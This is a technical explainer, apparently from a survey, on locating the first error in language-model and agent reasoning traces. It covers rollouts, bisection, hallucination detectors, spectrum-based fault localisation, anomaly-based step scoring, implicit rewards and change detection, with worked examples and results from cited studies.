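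The labelling rule helps explain the gap. Once an agent makes an error, every later step that depends on it also counts as wrong until the agent corrects it. Suppose a run has ten steps, and every step from step 4 onwards is wrong. A model that notices the problem only at step 6 labels eight of the ten steps correctly, but it gets no credit for the first error. On one set of tool-use tasks, Gemini 3 Flash without extended reasoning scored 77.6% on steps and 40.8% on first errors.

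First errors also come at different points in different tasks. In question answering, many occurred at step 1, often because the agent wrote a malformed tool call. In customer-service conversations, first errors came later, often when the agent broke a policy or misunderstood a new request.

Counting correct steps can also favour agents that stop early. Qwen3-4B completed the fewest tasks of the five agents in the benchmark but had a relatively high share of correct steps, because it tended to end difficult tasks before making more errors.

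## What a whole-answer label determines, and what re-running adds

Suppose two models answer the question about the contract file by stating the price and then subtracting the payments. The first states a wrong price 30% of the time but always subtracts correctly. The second always states the right price but subtracts incorrectly 30% of the time. If neither model corrects its mistakes, each gives a wrong answer 30% of the time. No number of whole-answer labels can distinguish the two, because any sequence of labels is equally likely under both.

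Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when different values of it produce the same distribution of data. Let a be the failure rate at step 1, and b the failure rate at step 2 among traces that got step 1 right:

(1 − a)(1 − b) = 0.7

The labels determine the 0.7, but many pairs of a and b satisfy the equation, including (0.3, 0), (0, 0.3) and (0.163, 0.163). The labels also limit each rate to at most 0.3, but only if the model never corrects a mistake. If step 2 corrected half of the wrong prices, the first model could misstate the price 60% of the time and still produce the same labels.

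### What can place the failure

Several kinds of extra information would separate the two models:

- A second task that asks only for the price. The first model fails it 30% of the time and the second never does, provided that each model states the price as reliably in both tasks.
- Knowledge that one step can't fail, for example because a program does the subtraction.
- Step-level labels. For these two models, checking the price in one wrong trace is enough.
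- The text of the traces. If the labels are sorted by the price each trace states, the first model's answers are all right after 52,000 and all wrong after any other price. The second model's traces all state 52,000, and 30% of them still end wrongly.

Sorting traces by text doesn't require knowing the correct price, but it works only if many traces share the same text. Long traces rarely do beyond the first few steps, so a trained predictor has to generalise from prefixes that are similar but not identical.

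An assumption about how steps affect the outcome can also help, but it may not be enough to identify which step is wrong. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to judge solutions and rewards it only for predicting whether the outcome is correct. The paper argues that if the validity of the steps determines the outcome, and the model needs its written thoughts to predict that outcome, then those thoughts must contain information about step correctness. However, that information could be only that some step is wrong, without identifying which one. In both two-step models above, the validity of the steps fully determines the outcome, yet their labels are indistinguishable.

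### What a predictor learns from the final label

A common training method copies the whole-answer label to every step and trains a predictor to guess it from each prefix. Subhnil and colleagues prove what such a predictor learns under ideal conditions. Suppose a share q of the traces that pass through a prefix end correctly. If the predictor outputs g for that prefix, its average loss is

−q ln g − (1 − q) ln(1 − g)

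This is smallest when g = q, so the ideal output is the expected outcome given the prefix, which is the continuation value V_t. Long traces supply more training examples than short ones, but this doesn't change the result, because each trace that passes through a given prefix supplies exactly one example for that prefix.

The predictor used by Subhnil and colleagues reads hidden states instead of text. If the hidden states leave out information in the prefix that affects the outcome, the ideal output is an average of V_t over all the prefixes that produce the same hidden states. Subhnil and colleagues did not test whether their hidden states leave out such information.

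The expected outcome after a step does not show whether the step is valid. In the six-step trace used earlier, step 2 states the old price and step 3 correctly adds up the payments, but the chance of a correct ending is 0.50 after each, so an ideal predictor would give them the same score. It would also give a low score to a valid step in a problem the model almost never solves.

The proof assumes unlimited data and a predictor that can assign any value to any prefix, so it doesn't show that a real network learns V_t accurately, or that final labels are useless for locating failures. Subhnil and colleagues prove separately that the exact values along a finished wrong trace determine its unrecoverable step, which is the one right after the last step with a value above 0.1. Labels combined with text could therefore locate that step in principle, if the predictor's values were accurate enough.

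### What a prefix leaves open

The paper's second proposition concerns the best reachable value, V*_t, which depends on steps the model has not yet written. A function of the prefix can return the exact V*_t only if all wrong traces with that prefix have the same V*_t.

Suppose the continuation value after step 2 is 0.05. In 5% of the wrong traces with this prefix, a later step brings the value back up to 0.40, and in the other 95% it never rises again. V*₂ is 0.40 in the first group and 0.05 in the second, but any function of the prefix must give both groups the same number. The mean, 0.0675, minimizes the average squared error but is wrong for every trace. The function also can't determine whether step 2 is already too late to recover, because that is true only in the second group. A different training label or a larger network would not help, because the prefix doesn't contain the information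 that distinguishes the two groups.

The proposition rules out exact recovery, but a predictor can still estimate the average. It applies only where V*_t varies among traces with the same prefix, and Subhnil and colleagues did not measure how often that happens. A continuation value between 0 and 1 does not imply such variation. For example, every later prefix might have a value of 0.5 until the model samples its final answer, in which case V*_t is 0.5 in every trace with that prefix. The proposition also doesn't apply to a predictor that reads the whole finished trace, or to the first invalid step. Whether a step follows from what precedes it depends only on the text up to that step, so a checker can decide this without seeing the rest.

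### Learning a good policy is a different task

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its actions. Outcome supervision reveals only the total reward for a whole trace, while process supervision reveals the reward for each step. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that if the data covers the relevant situations, outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, up to factors that grow polynomially with the number of steps. This result may seem to contradict the two-model example.

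Their method searches a set of candidate reward functions for the one whose step rewards best add up to the recorded totals. It then uses this function to evaluate policies, which are rules for choosing the next action. For any policy, the error in its predicted average total is at most a constant times

H^(3/2) · √(C · ln(|R|/δ) / n)

Here H is the number of steps, n is the number of traces, |R| is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the allowed chance that the bound fails. C measures coverage as the largest ratio, across all situations and actions, of how often the new policy takes an action in a situation to how often the policy that produced the data does. The proof also assumes that the true reward function is among the candidates.

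The bound applies to the total, so it allows errors in the individual steps. Suppose every trace takes the same two steps, with true rewards of 0.5 and 0.2, and the method estimates 0.2 and 0.5. The total is right, but both step rewards are wrong, and more data would not correct them. Jia and colleagues point out that a small error in the total doesn't rule out large step errors of opposite sign. Such errors may not matter for choosing a policy, but they make the step rewards useless for locating a failure.

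The result is also less favourable for language models than for many other systems. Suppose the old policy makes 20 binary choices at random and the new policy always makes the same choice. If the situation at each step doesn't depend on earlier choices, C is 2. In a language model, the situation is usually the entire text so far, which includes the earlier choices. The new policy's full sequence of choices then has a probability of 1, compared with 1 in 2²⁰ under the old policy, so C is more than a million. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their improvement essentially disappears in this case.

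Learning from totals can also be much harder when the learner has to collect its own data. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) construct two-step problems with d parameters where the number of samples needed grows exponentially in d with outcome feedback, but only as d² with feedback on each step. This gap does not arise in every problem, since they also give an algorithm that learns efficiently from outcomes alone when coverage is good and suitable function classes are available.

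The part of Jia and colleagues' work that allows rollouts is more directly relevant to locating failures. They study the advantage of an action, the expected outcome after taking it minus the expected outcome before. When each step only adds text, this is V_t − V_{t−1}, so a negative advantage is a fall in the continuation value. They prove that training with advantages as step rewards leads to the same best policy as the original reward. Using the values themselves as step rewards can lead to a worse policy.

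### Estimating the value by re-running

Rollouts create the repeated prefixes that ordinary traces lack. The procedure has five steps:

1. Cut the trace after step t, and keep the input and everything the model wrote up to that point.
2. Sample K continuations from this prefix.
3. Mark each final answer as right or wrong.
4. Divide the number of right answers by K to estimate V_t.
5. Repeat this at other steps and look for the fall.

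Re-running from intermediate steps distinguishes the two models introduced at the start of this section. Both have V₀ = 0.7. In a wrong trace from the first model, the price is wrong after step 1, so V₁ = 0. In a wrong trace from the second model, V₁ is still 0.7, and the value falls to 0 at step 2. Each label still applies to a whole answer, so the extra information comes from controlling where each continuation starts.

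An early use of this procedure was to label mathematics training data without human annotators. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) sampled eight continuations from each step and tried two kinds of label. The hard label is 1 if at least one continuation reaches the right answer, and the soft label is the share that do. They checked the labels against 160 steps they had marked by hand. The hard labels were 86% accurate with four continuations per step and became less accurate with more.

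Wang, Li and colleagues attribute the decline to false positives, which the definition makes likely. If a wrong step still leaves a 5% chance of a right answer, the chance that at least one continuation succeeds is 19% with four continuations, 34% with eight and 96% with 64. The soft label doesn't have this problem, because it gets closer to 0.05 as K grows. In their check, soft labels moved closer to the human marks with more continuations.

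The labels also depended on which model wrote the continuations. Larger models gave better labels, and a model that had not seen the test questions in training gave markedly worse ones. To diagnose a particular model's failure, that model therefore has to write the continuations, with the same sampling settings.

### How noisy the estimate is

When K is small, a recoverable prefix can easily appear unrecoverable. If the prefix's true value is 0.2 and K = 8, the chance that all eight rollouts fail is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. The table gives the chance that no rollout succeeds.

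| True value | K = 4 | K = 8 | K = 16 | K = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 81% | 66% | 44% | 19% |
| 0.1 | 66% | 43% | 19% | 3% |
| 0.2 | 41% | 17% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 0.4% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The risk grows with the number of prefixes tested. If ten prefixes in a row each have a true value of 0.2, the chance that at least one of them shows no success in eight rollouts is 84%. A rule that picks the first zero would therefore often place the failure too early. V*_t helps because a later prefix with some successes overrides an accidental zero.

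Falls are noisier than single values because each combines two estimates. When the true value is 0.5 at two neighbouring steps and K = 8, the difference between their estimates has a standard deviation of 0.25. An apparent fall of 25 percentage points could therefore easily be noise, and the largest of many such differences is likely to be bigger. Halving this noise takes four times as many rollouts.

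The cut-off also affects how much extra rollouts help. Subhnil and colleagues count a prefix as unrecoverable if its estimated value is at most 0.1, which allows no successes in 8 rollouts and at most one in 16. For a prefix with a true value of 0.2, doubling the rollouts from 8 to 16 therefore reduces the chance of wrongly counting it as unrecoverable only from 17% to 14%.

Those figures assume that all rollouts are random. In the study, one of the K rollouts always took the highest-scoring token, and only the others were sampled. If that rollout fails, the chances become 21% and 17%, and if it succeeds, they become 0% and about 4%. The estimate therefore mixes two ways of running the model, in proportions that depend on K.

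The study's comparisons show the effect of this noise. Agreement with a reference based on more rollouts was 0.638 for K = 8 and 0.754 for K = 16. The researchers also labelled some of the smaller model's traces twice, in two collections with different numbers of rollouts. In the smaller collection, they labelled 815 of these traces as becoming unrecoverable partway through. In the larger one, 84 of those 815 received a different label, usually that the model could hardly ever solve the problem.

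### Bisection

Testing every step takes a lot of compute, and *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) identifies the fixed number of rollouts as a bottleneck in producing step labels. Bisection reduces the number of prefixes to test. In *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) cut a wrong solution in the middle and sample k continuations. If any succeeds, they look for the error in the second half, and if none does, they look in the first. They then repeat the process on that half. For a solution with M steps, this takes about k·log₂M rollouts instead of k·M, or 32 instead of 128 when k = 8 and M = 16.

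With the same computing budget, the method, called OmegaPRM, produced 75 times as many training labels as testing every step. Bisecting 16 pieces accounts for only about a fourfold saving. The method also stores its rollouts and searches them for further errors, which presumably explains much of the rest of the gain.

Bisection works only if the quantity it tests never rises again after falling below the cut-off, but the continuation value can rise again. In the invented trace used earlier to define the unrecoverable step, it drops from 0.50 to 0.05 at step 2, recovers to 0.40 at step 3 and falls for good at step 4. A search that starts at step 3 finds 0.40, moves to the later steps and correctly returns step 4, but one that starts at step 2 finds 0.05, discards the later steps and wrongly returns step 2. V*_t never rises, so bisecting it would give the right answer from either start. But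 calculating V*₂ requires the values of the later steps, which bisection was supposed to avoid measuring.

Luo and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming no false positives or negatives, so that a correct prefix always yields at least one success and a prefix that contains an error never does. Real models break this assumption. If a model often corrects a certain error, the search passes over it and returns a later step. If a problem is too hard, even a correct prefix may yield no success, and the search returns a step that is too early. Luo and colleagues filtered out very hard and very easy problems to reduce this noise.

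Bisection also can't correct an earlier mistaken test result. Suppose the error is in the last of 16 pieces and every earlier prefix has a true value of 0.2. To find the error, the search needs at least one success in each of four tests. This happens 48% of the time with eight rollouts per test and 89% of the time with sixteen.

Subhnil and colleagues scan every second step, then bisect the interval in which V*_t first reaches the cut-off. They replayed this search on stored rollouts for 818 wrong traces by Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems. It came within two steps of the reference position in 80.4% of cases and read an average of 6.6 prefixes per trace.

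However, the search used the same rollout results that had defined the reference positions, so any misleading zero produced by chance affected the search and the reference in the same way. The 80.4% therefore measures how well a search that reads few prefixes reproduces the result of reading all the stored ones, not how often it finds the true unrecoverable step. Testing that would require new rollouts for the search and a reference based on many more rollouts.

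### The cost with a long file

These rollout studies used mathematics problems, whose questions are short. With the 260,000-token contract file, every rollout needs the whole file as input. Eight rollouts at each step of a 32-step trace make 256 rollouts and about 67 million input tokens. Bisection needs five tests, or 40 rollouts, and about 10 million input tokens, but it is harder to run in parallel because each cut depends on the result of the one before. Serving software can avoid most of the repetition in either method by processing the file once and storing the resulting internal states. Storing them takes memory, though, and every new token still has to attend to the stored file.

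Replacing the full file with the oracle evidence would make rollouts take much less compute, but it would also change what they measure. A model that has already used the old price may never return to an amendment hundreds of pages away. It is more likely to correct the mistake if its input is only the amendment and two payment records, so a prefix that is unrecoverable with the full file could look recoverable.

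A trained scorer is another possible substitute, but *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) reports that the step scorer it tested estimated the chance of success from a prefix poorly and became less reliable deeper into the reasoning.

### Right answers from invalid reasoning

A rollout counts as a success if its final answer is right, even if its reasoning is invalid. Subhnil and colleagues score continuations this way and acknowledge the problem. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) calls these false positives the main weakness of checking only final answers, although it suggests that its mathematics dataset may exaggerate them.

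How much this matters depends on the question. A model that starts from the old price of 48,000 needs a second, compensating mistake to arrive at 29,500. But if the question is whether the customer owes more than 20,000, the wrong balance of 25,500 also gives the right answer, "yes", and rollouts would show no fall in the continuation value after the error. With four answer options, guessing alone succeeds 25% of the time. At least one of eight guesses is right in 90% of cases, so the hard label would be "good" for almost any step. The true value under guessing, 0.25, is also above the 0.1 cut-off, so a trace could lose all connection to the evidence without ever counting as unrecoverable.

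This is a flaw if the aim is to find where the answer lost its grounding, but not if the aim is to predict whether the model will give the right answer, which is what V_t measures. Asking for an exact amount instead of a yes or no makes lucky successes rarer. A person or another model can also read the successful continuations and count only those whose reasoning is grounded, including any that openly correct an earlier mistake. If four of eight continuations give the right answer but three of them depend on an unsupported claim, the estimate falls from 0.5 to 0.125. However, this check requires the step-level judgement that rollouts were meant to avoid.

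## Learning where errors start from labels on whole answers

Rollouts locate a failure by generating new answers from chosen points of a single trace. Other methods learn from many outputs, each with a whole-answer label, then score every token or step of a new output. As the two models in the previous section showed, whole-answer labels alone aren't enough to locate an error, so each method needs an assumption in place of the missing step labels.

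| Method | Assumption in place of step labels |
|---|---|
| Multiple-instance learning | A wrong output has at least one bad token, and a right output has none |
| Spectrum-based localisation | The faulty action is more common in failed runs than in successful ones |
| Success-only attribution | Faulty steps differ from the steps of successful runs |
| Failure-only attribution | Most steps of a failed run are ordinary, and faulty steps differ from them |
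| Reward drops | A reward learned from whole outcomes falls most at the faulty step |
| Change detection | A measured signal behaves differently before and after the error |

### Outputs as bags of tokens

Multiple-instance learning trains a classifier when the labels belong to groups of items, called bags, instead of single items. Niu, Haddadi and Pang (2025), in *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection*, treat each output as a bag of tokens. Their method, HaMI, uses a small network f to turn each token's hidden state hᵢ into an error score. It then averages only the k highest scores in the output. For an output of l tokens:

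k = ⌊0.1 · l⌋ + 1

HaMI therefore judges a 10-token answer by its two highest-scoring tokens and a 500-token trace by its 51 highest. If A_wrong is this average for a wrong answer and A_right is the average for a right one, the main training loss is

L_MIL = 1 − A_wrong + A_right

For example, top scores of 0.9 and 0.7 in a wrong answer and 0.3 and 0.1 in a right one give 1 − 0.8 + 0.2 = 0.4. Training raises the top scores in wrong answers and lowers them in right ones. A smoothness term penalises jumps between neighbouring tokens:

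L_smooth = (f(hᵢ) − f(hᵢ₋₁))²

The full version of HaMI also samples several answers to the same question and measures how many agree in meaning. It multiplies the hidden states by a factor that grows with this agreement. The factor is the same for every token in an answer, so it can help detect a wrong answer but adds no information about where the error is.

*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (Fujikawa and Sato, 2026) replaces the top-k average with max pooling. Its network computes a list of features for each token and keeps the highest value of each feature anywhere in the output. The final score is a weighted sum of these maxima, so it can combine evidence from different tokens. If a feature has the value 4 at one token and 0 at the other 199, its maximum is 4, but its average over all 200 tokens is 0.02.

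Both studies gave models no passages to answer from, so they test factual correctness, not grounding. The table gives average AUC, calculated from the figures in the two papers. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level. The short answers come from three models and four sets of questions. The long answers are responses to LongFact prompts, which ask for detailed factual answers. Their average length ranges from 188 to 983 tokens, depending on the model and the length limit.

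| Detector | Short answers (Niu and colleagues) | Short answers (Fujikawa and Sato) | Long answers (Fujikawa and Sato) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token only (SAPLMA) | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| HaMI, one answer | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| HaMI, several answers | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Max pooling | – | 0.89 | 0.80 |

Selecting tokens helps only a little on short answers, and in the second study it doesn't help on average. The last token's hidden state can reveal an error anywhere in a short sentence. Reading the whole output helps more with long answers. However, two of the models had only 69 and 35 wrong answers to train on at the longer limit, and GPT-5 mini judged the long answers from its own knowledge.

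Neither study measured whether the highest-scoring tokens mark the error. Niu and colleagues show examples in which high scores fall near the answer to the question. Fujikawa and Sato leave locating errors within claims and finding invalid mathematical steps to future work.

### When the bag assumption fails

The assumption suits a one-sentence answer that contains a single fact, but it often fails for reasoning traces. A truncated trace may be labeled "wrong" only because it has no answer, even though none of its tokens is bad. Training would still raise the scores of some of those tokens.

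A right answer can also contain a bad step. The earlier five-step trace corrects a wrong payment total and is labeled "right", so HaMI's loss lowers the wrong total's score if that score is among the highest. The detector may therefore learn to ignore mistakes that models usually repair, which helps it predict the outcome but makes it worse at finding the first invalid step.

Even when the assumption holds, the loss doesn't depend on the order of the tokens. Suppose that a trace has four steps, the error is in step 2, and only the highest score counts. These two sets of scores give the same L_MIL:

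| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Sum of smoothness terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak at the error | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.28 |
| Peak at the end | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.64 |

The smoothness term favours a peak at the end, because a peak in the middle has a jump on each side. The last step may also be easier to recognise as wrong, since its hidden state can reflect everything before it. Choosing the earliest token above a threshold instead of the highest-scoring one would help only if the error also scores above it, which the loss doesn't require.

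### Counting actions across repeated runs

Spectrum-based localisation comes from software testing, where it ranks parts of a program by how often they run in failed and successful tests. For an agent, the tester runs the same task many times and ranks its actions. One common ranking is the Ochiai score:

Ochiai = n_cf / √((n_cf + n_uf) · (n_cf + n_cs))

Here n_cf is the number of failed runs that contain the action, n_uf is the number of failed runs without it, and n_cs is the number of successful runs that contain it. Suppose an agent answers the question about the contract file 20 times and fails in ten of them:

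| Action | Failed runs | Successful runs | Ochiai score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports a balance of 25,500 | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.89 |
| States the old price | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0.80 |
| Opens the file | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0.71 |
| Miscopies a payment | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.45 |

The score correctly ranks the old price above opening the file, which every run has to do. But it ranks the wrong balance first, even though the old price caused that error. The old price scores lower because two runs stated it, corrected it and succeeded. The miscopied payment ranks last, although it occurs only in failures. When failed and successful runs are equal in number, an action found only in failures must occur in more than half of them to outrank one that occurs in every run.

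If every run fails, the score depends only on how common an action is, and opening the file gets the maximum score of 1. The method therefore needs a task that the agent sometimes solves.

*Who is Introducing the Failure?* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea to teams of agents. Its method, FAMAS, reruns a failed task 20 times. A language model turns each log into entries that give the agent, its action and the resulting state, then merges entries with the same meaning. Without merging, two differently worded searches for the same thing would count as different actions.

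FAMAS starts from a formula called Kulczynski2 instead of Ochiai. It averages two shares: the share of failed runs that contain the action, and the share of runs with the action that failed. FAMAS then adjusts for how much each agent does and multiplies the score by a factor for repetition within the original failed run. If the action occurs f times in that run, the factor is

α = 1 + log_{1/λ}(f), with λ = 0.9

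The factor is 1 for an action that occurs once and about 7.6 for one that occurs twice. The base score is at most 1, and the two adjustments for agent activity can at most quadruple it, so repetition strongly affects the ranking.

The table gives the percentage of Who&When failures for which each method ranked the labelled action first. GPT-4o read the log step by step and had access to the correct answer to the task.

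| Method | Automatically generated teams (126 runs) | Hand-built team (58 runs) | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 19.1 | 4.2 | 14.4 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 25.5 | 7.0 | 19.7 |
| Ochiai | 19.8 | 25.9 | 21.7 |
| FAMAS | 23.8 | 41.4 | 29.3 |

FAMAS's advantage was mainly on the hand-built team. On the automatically generated teams, Ochiai was barely better than chance, and GPT-4o was slightly better than FAMAS. Ge and colleagues attribute the difference to the hand-built team's longer logs, which give the method more to compare. The scoring may also contribute. FAMAS ranks merged entries, so a hit identifies a kind of action but not which occurrence caused the failure. Long logs have more repeated actions, which makes this scoring more lenient, whereas a random choice among steps has to pick the exact step.

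Each diagnosis took 105 minutes on average, mostly to rerun the task and process the logs. Cutting the reruns from 20 to five lowered the number of correct diagnoses only from 54 to an average of 46. The researchers had to rebuild the agent teams from the information in the benchmark, so the rebuilt teams may not behave exactly like the original ones.

### Counting errors that a run repaired

The old price dropped from first place in the ranking because two runs recovered from it. *Trajectory-Guided Fault Localization for Agent Skill Evolution* (Ge, Xie et al., 2026) addresses this problem with SkillMorph, a system that revises the written instructions, or skills, that coding agents follow. For each action in a successful run, a language model reads a few steps on either side and decides whether the action introduced an error. If it did, SkillMorph counts the action as evidence of failure,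 even though the run succeeded.

In the contract example, the old price now has ten runs as evidence of failure and none as evidence of success. The number of runs with such evidence rises from 10 to 12, so the scores become:

- States the old price: 10/√(12 × 10) = 0.91
- Reports a balance of 25,500: 8/√(12 × 8) = 0.82
- Opens the file: 10/√(12 × 20) = 0.65

The error origin now ranks above its consequence. But SkillMorph no longer relies on whole-answer labels alone, because the language model also judges individual steps. This task is narrower than finding the cause of a failure in a whole log, since the model only has to detect an error that the agent later repaired.

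SkillMorph also combines the counts from different tasks and adjusts them after each revision of the skills. An action gets more weight if it has become more common in failures and less if it has become rarer.

The researchers tested SkillMorph by how well agents performed with the revised skills, not by whether it had found the right action. They used 49 software-engineering skills with ten tasks each and kept the revision and test tasks separate. With the original skills, the agent solved 68.0% of tasks in all three attempts. With SkillMorph's revisions, this rose to 88.4%, compared with 84.9% for the strongest of four other methods.

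The improvement is only indirect evidence for the ranking, because no experiment tried a different ranking and left the rest of the system unchanged. When SkillMorph used only the top-ranked action in each round, the agent solved 69.4% of tasks in all three attempts, hardly more than with the original skills. The top action may often have been the wrong one, or the skills may have had several faults that needed repair.

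### Learning only from successful runs

Repeated runs of the same task are not always possible. Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, instead train on successful runs of different tasks and look for steps in a failed run that don't fit the pattern. Their method, OAT, uses a language model to represent each step as a list of numbers, hₜ. A smaller network learns how these representations change over a successful run and produces a reconstruction ĥₜ of each one. The score of a step is its reconstruction error:

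eₜ = ‖hₜ − ĥₜ‖²

OAT flags either the three steps with the highest scores or every step above a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that OAT flags about 20% of steps in successful runs that the network did not train on. A successful run of 20 steps would produce about four false alarms.

The data were 103 successful and 88 failed runs from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark for tool-using agents. People marked every step with an uncorrected error that contributed to a failure. The table shows how well each method found those steps. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged steps that people had marked) and recall (the share of marked steps that the method flagged).

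| Method | F1 | Runs with at least one marked step flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One random step | 0.255 | 28.4% |
| GPT-5 | 0.181 | 25.0% |
| Isolation forest | 0.411 | 78.4% |
| OAT, top three steps | 0.420 | 77.7% |
| OAT, threshold | 0.435 | 56.6% |

An isolation forest, a standard method for finding unusual data points, scored each step separately and did almost as well as OAT. Modelling how a run develops therefore added little on these tasks.

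On Who&When, OAT's top three steps included the labelled one in 45.1% of runs. A single random step matched the label in 13.7% of runs, so three different random steps would include it in about 41%. OAT still ranked the labelled step well above the average step, with an AUC of 0.758 compared with 0.584 for GPT-5. It is therefore more useful for narrowing down a long log than for identifying the exact step.

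This method can miss a mistake that looks ordinary. "The current price is 48,000" could appear in a successful run about another contract, so it looks unusual only if the representation also captures its conflict with the amendment. The method may also give a high score to a sensible attempt to repair an error, if such attempts are rare in successful runs.

### Learning only from failed runs

Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, train their method, SOAP, on failed runs without labels for the faulty steps. SOAP also represents each step as a list of numbers. It stacks the lists from all the runs and uses singular value decomposition to find the main directions in which they vary. Frequent patterns, such as writing style and common tool calls, mostly determine the leading directions.

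SOAP selects a band C of these directions and measures how strongly a step's representation v lies along them:

q(v) = average of (v · d)² over the directions d in C

S(v) = 1 / (q(v) + ε)

Here ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A step with little weight in the band gets a high score.

A later step may score higher than the error origin because it repeats or exposes the mistake. SOAP therefore passes some of each step's score back to earlier steps. It measures how much attention step t pays to each earlier step i and scales these weights w to add up to 1. The new score is

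Bᵢ = (Σ w_{i,t} · Sₜ) / (Σ w_{i,t}), summed over later steps t

S̃ᵢ = Sᵢ + γ · Bᵢ

In this invented trace, γ is 0.6 and the last step gives equal weight to the first two:

| Step | Original score | Average passed back | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The current price is 48,000. | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| 2. The payments come to 22,500. | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 3. The balance is 25,500. | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.80 |

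With the new scores, SOAP correctly selects the first step instead of the last. However, the second step, which is valid, now also scores higher than the last. Only one step comes after it, so the formula gives it that step's full score no matter how small the attention weight is. If the first step's original score had been 0.50 instead of 0.60, SOAP would have selected the second step.

The next table shows how often each method identified the exact step. ErrorProbe, run here with GPT-4o, is a prompting method that pairs an analyst with a verifier. The results for OAT and in the first SOAP column both use Qwen3.5-9B to represent the steps.

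| Failed runs | SOAP, Qwen3.5-9B | SOAP, DeepSeek-8B | ErrorProbe | OAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, automatically generated | 47.6% | 45.5% | 38.6% | 16.7% |
| Who&When, hand-built | 34.5% | 28.7% | 21.8% | 10.1% |
| CORRECT-Error | 61.8% | 64.7% | 59.5% | 56.5% |
| TraceElephant, CaptainAgent | 35.7% | 42.6% | 27.1% | 15.4% |
| TraceElephant, Magentic-One | 23.2% | 30.4% | 28.3% | 18.8% |

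Some of these test sets are small. The one from Who&When's hand-built runs contains only half of them, or 29 runs, so with Qwen3.5-9B, SOAP's lead over ErrorProbe there is fewer than four runs. The high figures on CORRECT-Error are partly due to short logs, since the median log in two of its seven parts has only two turns.

SOAP doesn't train on step labels, but Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used the labels on 20% of the runs to select its band, model layers and γ. On the automatically generated Who&When runs, the selected band alone found 39.2% of errors. The leading directions found 12.7%, all directions 12.2%, and random directions 13.2%. These three are all below the 19.1% that Ge and colleagues give for choosing a step at random. SOAP's result on these runs therefore depended on about 25 labelled examples. On the hand-built runs, the leading directions did as well as the selected band.

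Passing scores back raised accuracy from 39.2% to 47.6% on the automatically generated runs, while a simple preference for earlier steps reached 40.7%. Passing scores back had little effect on the hand-built runs or on CORRECT-Error, where accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 61.8%. Attention therefore helped find where the error started in one setting, but these results do not show that it does so in general.

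### Drops in a learned reward

Reinforcement learning on whole-answer labels can also produce a score for each token. Suppose training gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model. Let π₀ be the original model and π the trained one. The implicit reward of token yₜ after prefix sₜ₋₁ is

rₜ = β · ln(π(yₜ | sₜ₋₁) / π₀(yₜ | sₜ₋₁))

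A token's reward is negative if training made that token less likely. The step with the steepest drop is the one whose token rewards have the lowest sum.

The link to the error is clearest if training reaches its exact optimum. If p is the original model's continuation value at prefix s, then

rₜ = U(sₜ) − U(sₜ₋₁), where U(s) = β · ln(1 − p + p · e^{1/β})

The implicit reward is then a fall or rise in that value, measured on a curved scale. The choice of β can change which fall is steepest, as in this invented trace:

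| Point in the trace | p | U with β = 1 | U with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the price | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.93 |
| After the trace states the old price | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.70 |
| After the trace dismisses the amendment | 0.001 | 0.00 | 0.31 |

The steepest drop is at the old price with β = 1, but at the dismissal of the amendment with β = 0.1, because the curve magnifies differences between very small chances of success. In practice, training doesn't reach the exact optimum, so the implicit reward can also reflect changes in wording or length unrelated to correctness.

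Inverse reinforcement learning works from demonstrations instead. It looks for step rewards that make the choices in a set of good traces the best available, so it assumes that the demonstrator chose well at each step. Low rewards in a new trace then suggest errors.

Different step rewards can explain the same demonstrations equally well. Suppose a trace states the old price at step 2 and reports the wrong balance at step 4:

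| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward A | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Reward B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Adding Φ(sₜ) − Φ(sₜ₋₁) to reward A at each step gives reward B, where Φ is any function of the prefix that is 0 at the start and end of every trace. Here Φ is 1 after steps 2 and 3. The added terms cancel over a whole trace, so the same choices are best under both rewards. Demonstrations therefore can't distinguish the two rewards, however many there are, even though the blame falls on the error origin under A and on the final balance under B.

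### Detecting the moment of change

Quickest change detection treats the problem as monitoring. A detector reads one measurement xₜ at a time, such as a probe's score, and raises an alarm soon after the measurements start to behave differently. Let f₀ be their distribution before the change and f₁ the distribution after it. The standard CUSUM method starts from W₀ = 0 and keeps a running total of the evidence for a change:

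Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + ln(f₁(xₜ)/f₀(xₜ)))

It raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold h. If the measurements are independent and both distributions are known, the average time to a false alarm is at least eʰ. For large h, the average delay after a real change is about h/D, where D is the average of ln(f₁(x)/f₀(x)) after the change.

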